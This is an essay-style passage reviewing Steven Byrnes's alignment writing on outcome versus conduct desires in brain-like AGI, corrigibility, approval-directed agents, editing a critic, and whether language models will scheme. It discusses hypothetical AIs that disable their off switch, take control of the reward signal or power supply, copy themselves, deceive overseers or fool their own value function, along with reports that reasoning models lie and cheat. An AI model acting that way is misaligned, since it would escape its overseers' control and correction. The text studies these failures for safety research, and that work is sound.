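In artificial agents, a learned critic that scores predicted states can support expert planning, and an actor trained on enough imagined experience can behave flexibly without looking ahead. Because both kinds of agent can do well, we can't tell from their success which method a brain uses.

The comparison of MuZero's parts may not apply to animals, although it resembles what Miller and colleagues found in rats, whose orbitofrontal cortex seemed to use value for learning and not for choosing. MuZero's Atari training used 20 billion frames of play, so its actor had time to learn what the search had found. Hamrick and colleagues also trained their agents for a long time, then tested them mostly on the same task. Animals often have to act after only a few experiences, or just after their needs or surroundings have changed, and planning at the moment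 of choice should help most then. Even the most general of these programs are narrow once trained. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, AlphaZero's method works for three games, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

We may learn more from planners' errors than from their successes. Any brain that searches with a learned critic risks choosing plans that the critic overrates, whatever its neurons are like. That is a reason to consider only a few plans, suggested by habit or by other people, even if the brain could imagine many more. This might explain why people rarely search widely before they act, though limited time and memory would explain it too.

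None of these experiments tests whether the brain scores outcomes alone or whole thoughts. Programmers could compare the two directly by training two agents that differ only in whether the critic receives the action along with the predicted outcome. Both might earn equally high rewards, so it would be more useful to check which one makes the same mistakes as people, such as staying with a familiar action when a new one leads to the same result.

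## What the answer means for aligning an agent

A plan can reach a good result by bad means, so it matters for safety whether a critic scores the action as well as its result. Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory and works out that it could make more paperclips if nobody could switch it off. If it scores only the final number of paperclips, it has a reason to disable the switch, but it may leave the switch alone if it also gives defying its owners a low score.

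In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes separates these two kinds of desire. A *consequentialist desire* concerns the state of the world after the agent has carried out its plan, especially long after. Other desires can concern anything, including what the agent does along the way. This division doesn't quite match the one between Herd's view and Byrnes's, because an agent that scores only predicted outcomes could still dislike something that happens partway through a plan, such as its owners losing control of the factory. But only an agent that also scores actions could dislike defying its owners when it expects nothing bad to come of it.

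### Power and the off switch

An agent with goals for the distant future has reason to protect those goals, as well as to gather resources and keep itself running. If it wants to cure cancer, it will want to keep that goal until it succeeds, because people would stay ill if it lost interest.

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change its goals. It must not disable its off switch, and it should repair the switch if it breaks, but it also must not press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it. Researchers tried in the 2010s to write a goal that would produce all of this behaviour, and the problem was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote. He suspects that no goal purely about future states would produce it.

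One reason to expect such goals anyway is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another until he is back to the first pizza and has only lost money. Byrnes replies that the customer has lost out only if he cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is spending a little money on something he enjoys.

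Byrnes's own sketch is an agent that judges each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the two scores. With invented scores and equal weights, it might compare three plans like this:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory under supervision | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
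| Disable the switch | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Disable the switch, hand back control in ten years | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The agent chooses supervision. This depends on the word "remain", because an agent that wanted humans to *end up* in control could give the third plan a 9 on that count as well, and would choose it. The choice also depends on the weights. If paperclips counted for 80% of the total, supervision would score 6.6 and disabling the switch would score 8.

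Byrnes thinks such an agent would not rewrite itself to drop the second desire, because a plan to do that would score badly on human control. He admits that it would make fewer paperclips than an agent that cared about nothing else, and that he doesn't know how it would apply the idea of human control in unfamiliar situations. One commenter found the proposal far too abstract and asked him to define "the humans remain in control" mathematically for a toy world. Another pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had used goals defined over whole histories, so they can't have failed because they considered only future states. Both criticisms are fair. The sketch shows that the two kinds of desire can coexist in one agent, but it doesn't show how to build them.

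### Two social rewards

People have both kinds of desire, so Byrnes looks for a way to copy whatever produces them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that a team has built a powerful brain-like AGI that doesn't care about people, and that the team asks him what reward function to write instead. He starts from two rewards that he believes are innate in humans.

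*Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. This produces a consequentialist desire for others to feel good. Byrnes expects that a superintelligent AI with only this desire would do something like strap everyone to tables with heroin drips.

*Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want others to like them and give them credit. Byrnes thinks it also responds to imagined approval, so people come to take pride in being honest or helpful when nobody is watching. These are desires about conduct, and he hopes they would hold back the drive to maximise pleasure.

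If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward also explains many human plans that seem aimed purely at an outcome. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels rewarded before they get the car, starting as soon as they begin the plan, because they are proud of it and tell friends about it, or imagine telling them. He points out that people are often suspicious of anyone who takes a well-paid job purely to give the money away, a plan whose first step traditionally earns little admiration.

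Byrnes attributes both rewards to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but these are hypotheses. One reader complained that an idea broad enough to explain saving for a car could explain almost anything, and said they couldn't see what the idea predicted that other theories didn't.

### An admired person in the evaluator's place

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes develops the idea of pride. The concept of an *approval-directed agent*, which does only what its human supervisor would want it to do, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes uses an analysis by another researcher, Abram Demski, to explain why this is hard.

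Demski begins with an agent that tries to maximise the output of its own utility function. It can succeed by editing the function to give higher numbers. Programmers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with its current function, which gives a low score to the plan of editing it. An agent that tries to maximise a person's approval can likewise succeed by deceiving or brainwashing the person. Programmers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan by what the person would think of it now.

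Byrnes believes some people already work this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might be able to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but the plan feels bad to Alex now because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Suppose Hugh's future praise is worth 6 to Alex and the thought of Hugh's disgust is worth −9. The plan then scores −3, even if Alex is certain that Hugh would never find out.

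A human can't inspect the millions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned imitation of its supervisor to judge them, and the imitation could be wrong. The imitation would also be limited to the supervisor's knowledge. If the AI were inventing new technology, its plans could involve ideas the supervisor had never heard of. Byrnes has no solution to either problem. One commenter saw no way to correct imagined approval once it drifted from what is good. Another wondered whether a group of AIs might come to seek each other's approval instead of people's.

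Byrnes replied to the first commenter that he is offering a clue, not a plan. Some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that those they love will despise them for it. He argues that if a few people sometimes do this, a brain can do it, and researchers can try to learn how.

Byrnes expects an AI that wants approval to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because every time Hugh praises the AI, it has come across well to him, whether or not it was honest. Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves wine may come to admire people who know about wine, and then take pride in being such a person. Similarly, an AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes says his own scruples about honesty developed this way. This plan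 is his favourite for a first brain-like AGI, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

### Do outcome desires win in the end?

Byrnes's main worry about these plans is that the desire for an outcome will eventually override the desire to behave well. He argues this in the *Notes* through a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist.

The pessimist suggests that good conduct depends on a chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out. A superintelligent AI could tell lies that nobody could detect, so nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet hardly minds annoying people with honest disagreement. He is bothered instead by falling short of his own standard. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance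 of power, but only in an agent that is set up the right way.

The pessimist then describes how a desire for good conduct could fail gradually. An AI wants to fill the universe with pleasure and also to follow society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but without quite intending to, it keeps nudging the norms until they permit what it wants. The optimist answers that this assumes the AI pursues good conduct stupidly. If it sincerely cared about norms, it would notice the pattern, dislike it and stop. The pessimist objects that the optimist treats the desire as being about present conduct when arguing that it is safe, but about the future when arguing that it is wise. The optimist sees no contradiction, since a person can want a life story in which they behave well now and also help bring about a good future.

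The optimist also argues that if Sympathy Reward were overwhelmingly strong, the AI would maximise pleasure and nothing else, and if it were almost zero, it would have no effect, so there should be settings in between at which it matters without overriding everything else. The pessimist accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes ends closer to the optimist. He now thinks it was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but still regards it as a way the plan could fail in practice.

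The argument about strength is weaker than it looks, because the right setting may depend on how capable the agent is. Suppose a plan's score is 0.004 times the pleasure it produces, minus 5 if it involves serious misconduct. An honest plan that produces 10 units of pleasure scores 0.04, and a ruthless one that produces 1,000 scores 4 − 5 = −1, so the agent chooses the honest plan. If the agent becomes powerful enough for the ruthless plan to produce 10,000 units, that plan scores 40 − 5 = 35, and the agent chooses it instead. Programmers could avoid this by limiting how much any outcome can add to the score, but then the agent's safety would depend on that limit rather than on the balance.

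*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews three broader arguments for expecting purely consequentialist AI. The first is that such AIs will outcompete the rest. Byrnes answers that the mathematician John von Neumann cared about more than outcomes, yet an AI equal to a million fast copies of him could probably prevent any rival from arising. The second is the pessimist's argument that desires about outcomes win out over other desires within a single mind. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. The third, that training selects for ruthless pursuit of reward, worries him most. The usual reward functions depend only on behaviour, so they can't distinguish an agent that does nothing bad from one that never gets caught. Elsewhere Byrnes calls all three arguments "directionally valid".

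Another critic added that desires about conduct may not pass to an agent's successors. An AI that wants more people to live will build successors that want the same, but an AI that only objects to murdering anyone itself might build one without that objection. Byrnes suggested giving the agent a desire for the world to keep a certain property at every moment, such as people having power over their own lives. This desire doesn't refer to the agent, so it could carry over to a successor. The agent also couldn't satisfy it by taking power now and giving it back later, because the property has to hold the whole time.

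A commenter on the *Notes* proposed leaving the agent's goals alone and making it averse to risk, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an agent should prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied that doing nothing may also be a gamble if another company is about to release a dangerous AI. Suppose the agent can either rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants, or give honest advice, which might persuade people to stop the rival AI and leave the agent with its small payment. If the option it chooses fails, the rival destroys it. The agent prefers everything it wants to the small payment, so however much it dislikes risk, honest advice can be the better bet only if it works more than half the time.

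### Editing the critic

Herd proposes a more direct method. If a critic's scores govern an agent's planning, programmers could prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, then raise the weights that connect the active concepts to the critic. The agent would then favour plans containing those concepts, and the critic would gradually train its habits to match. Herd thinks this would be better than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what the agent had learned from it.

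The proposal depends on several demanding conditions. The agent must understand the world well enough to have the right concepts while people still control it. Its critic must govern most of what it does, and the commenter who raised the heroin objection doubted that it would. The programmers must know what they want the agent to value, and they must be able to call up the right concept or find it inside the network. Herd accepts that most of the alignment problem would remain, and he worries that the agent's values could shift once it was beyond human control.

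The edited values could change even before that, because the critic keeps learning. Suppose the edit gives flourishing a value of 10 but the reward function gives no reward for it. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty unrewarded experiences would reduce the value to about 1.2. The programmers would have to change the reward function too, or stop the critic from learning. Byrnes sees a problem with both options. A critic that keeps learning will eventually meet situations in which the reward function no longer measures what its designers intended. If the critic stops learning, the agent's concepts will still change, until the old values no longer mean what they did.

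The agent's concepts may also differ from ours from the start. In the simple critic that multiplies each number in a concept's code by a weight, suppose the agent's code for human flourishing is (1, 0.5) and both weights are 0. The programmers raise each weight by 8 times the matching number, to 8 and 4, so flourishing now scores 8 + 2 = 10. But if the code for "people say they are happy" is (0.9, 0.8), it scores 7.2 + 3.2 = 10.4. The agent would then prefer that people say they are happy rather than that they flourish, which the programmers didn't intend. Byrnes doubts that anyone could install a complicated idea this way. He has more hope for concepts that are simple, concrete or tied to people's feelings.

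### Plans that fool the value function

Even a critic with good values can misjudge plans unlike any it has learned from, as MuZero's critic did. The reward function usually corrects such mistakes after the agent tries the plan. But *Foom & Doom 2* points out that if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function, the correction comes too late.

In Byrnes's model, the Thought Generator, which proposes plans, has most of the intelligence, and the value function that judges them is simple. One reader of Byrnes's work had a worse fear, that a clever planner with its own aims might develop inside the Thought Generator and learn to present its plans so that the value function approved them. He also suggested that the value function might learn to rely on the world model's estimates of what would serve the agent's goals, since these were often better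 than its own, and that the world model would then determine the goals.

Byrnes thinks a hidden planner is unlikely, because programmers would design the world model to search for good predictions, not for every possible kind of program. He also thinks the value function doesn't need to understand a plan. If someone thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet to eat the candy inside, the world model predicts whether this will work, and the value function only has to respond to the idea of eating candy. An agent can come to value "doing what serves my goals", but only if acting on that idea has led to reward. Announcing a goal, such as maximising the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, wouldn't make Byrnes care about it.

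This is a good answer to the fear of a second agent with secret aims. But the Thought Generator can mislead the value function without having any aims. Byrnes says that by searching for thoughts that score highly, the Thought Generator is also, in effect, searching for ways to distort the scores. The planners that did worse in new mazes as they searched longer had the same problem. A more capable Thought Generator would find more scoring errors, and the value function would have no way to recognise them.

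### Would the agent want reward itself?

An agent that understands its own workings can predict reward as an outcome, just as it can predict food or money. It might then want reward more than the things that usually lead to it. Turner argued that training by reward doesn't by itself produce this desire, and Byrnes agrees. In his model, the agent must first have a concept of reward, and then that concept must gain value.

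How much value the idea of reward gains depends on when the agent learns it. Suppose an agent already values cake at 6 when it first understands that it has a reward signal, and cake brings a reward of 10. If it thinks of both cake and reward whenever it eats cake, the prediction error of 4 raises the value of both. When learning ends, cake is worth 8 and the idea of reward is worth 2. If cake had already been worth 10, there would have been no error, and the idea of reward would have gained nothing. But if the agent thought about reward while discovering many new pleasures, the idea would gain a little value each time, and the desire for reward could become strong. Byrnes thinks most people have a weak version of this desire, since they want to feel good but also care about other things.

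A reader suggested hiding the reward signal from the agent's world model so that the agent would never form a concept of reward. The reader said this would work only until the agent looked at its own code.

An agent that wanted reward could be dangerous, because before it set its reward to the maximum, it would predict that people would soon switch it off and repair the fault. It would therefore have reason to take control of its surroundings first, perhaps including the power supply. Byrnes concludes that designers need the critic to learn from reward well enough to give the agent useful desires, but not so perfectly that it assigns a high value to seizing the reward signal. He doesn't know how to achieve this.

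### Are today's language models evidence?

This matters most if someone builds a brain-like AGI. Language models already do a lot of useful work and mostly seem friendly, so many researchers doubt that capable AI will be ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes this friendliness to how the models gain their competence. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, and its predictions then become its behaviour, so it picks up human kindness along with human skill. People, by contrast, can learn from others without copying them. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the queue only if they want some or want to fit in. A brain-like AGI would likewise learn from people without wanting to be like them, unless its reward function made it want to.

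Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He gives a partly made-up example of a model that must prove a difficult theorem. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation doubles the chance of success about 156 times and the later training about 8 times, so by this count imitation accounts for 95% of the improvement, not 99%. The share also depends heavily on the measure, since those last eight doublings take the model from almost never finding the proof to finding it nearly a third of the time.

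He expects the two kinds of training to affect motives differently. Training on feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that hides a scheme, because the two look the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards success by any means, so he thinks it makes scheming more likely. He bases this partly on that general argument and partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones.

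Others draw more hopeful conclusions from the same models. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) wanted to reconsider his estimate of the danger after finding that Claude Code, a programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and corrigible. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes answers that he is mainly concerned with far more capable systems, which would differ from today's models even if they came out of the same research. A commenter on that essay suggested that a model that imitates people through long tasks could also acquire their social instincts, and so plan over long periods without becoming ruthless. This challenges Byrnes directly, because the AI would get both long-term competence and human motives from imitation.

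Byrnes also doubts that imitation can take language models far beyond what people already know, but results from 2026 make that doubt harder to defend. A commenter on his essay about approval-directed agents pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that language models had made new discoveries in many fields. By then, the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. A model can't have copied a discovery that nobody had made, though it may have combined methods it learned from people.

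We can't tell from the discoveries how much of the models' competence came from reinforcement learning, and the leading companies publish too little about their training to settle it. Byrnes has said that his estimate could become wrong if developers scaled up reinforcement learning enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. If reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress, he was probably wrong about how far language models could go, and the friendliness of earlier models is a weaker reason to trust the new ones.
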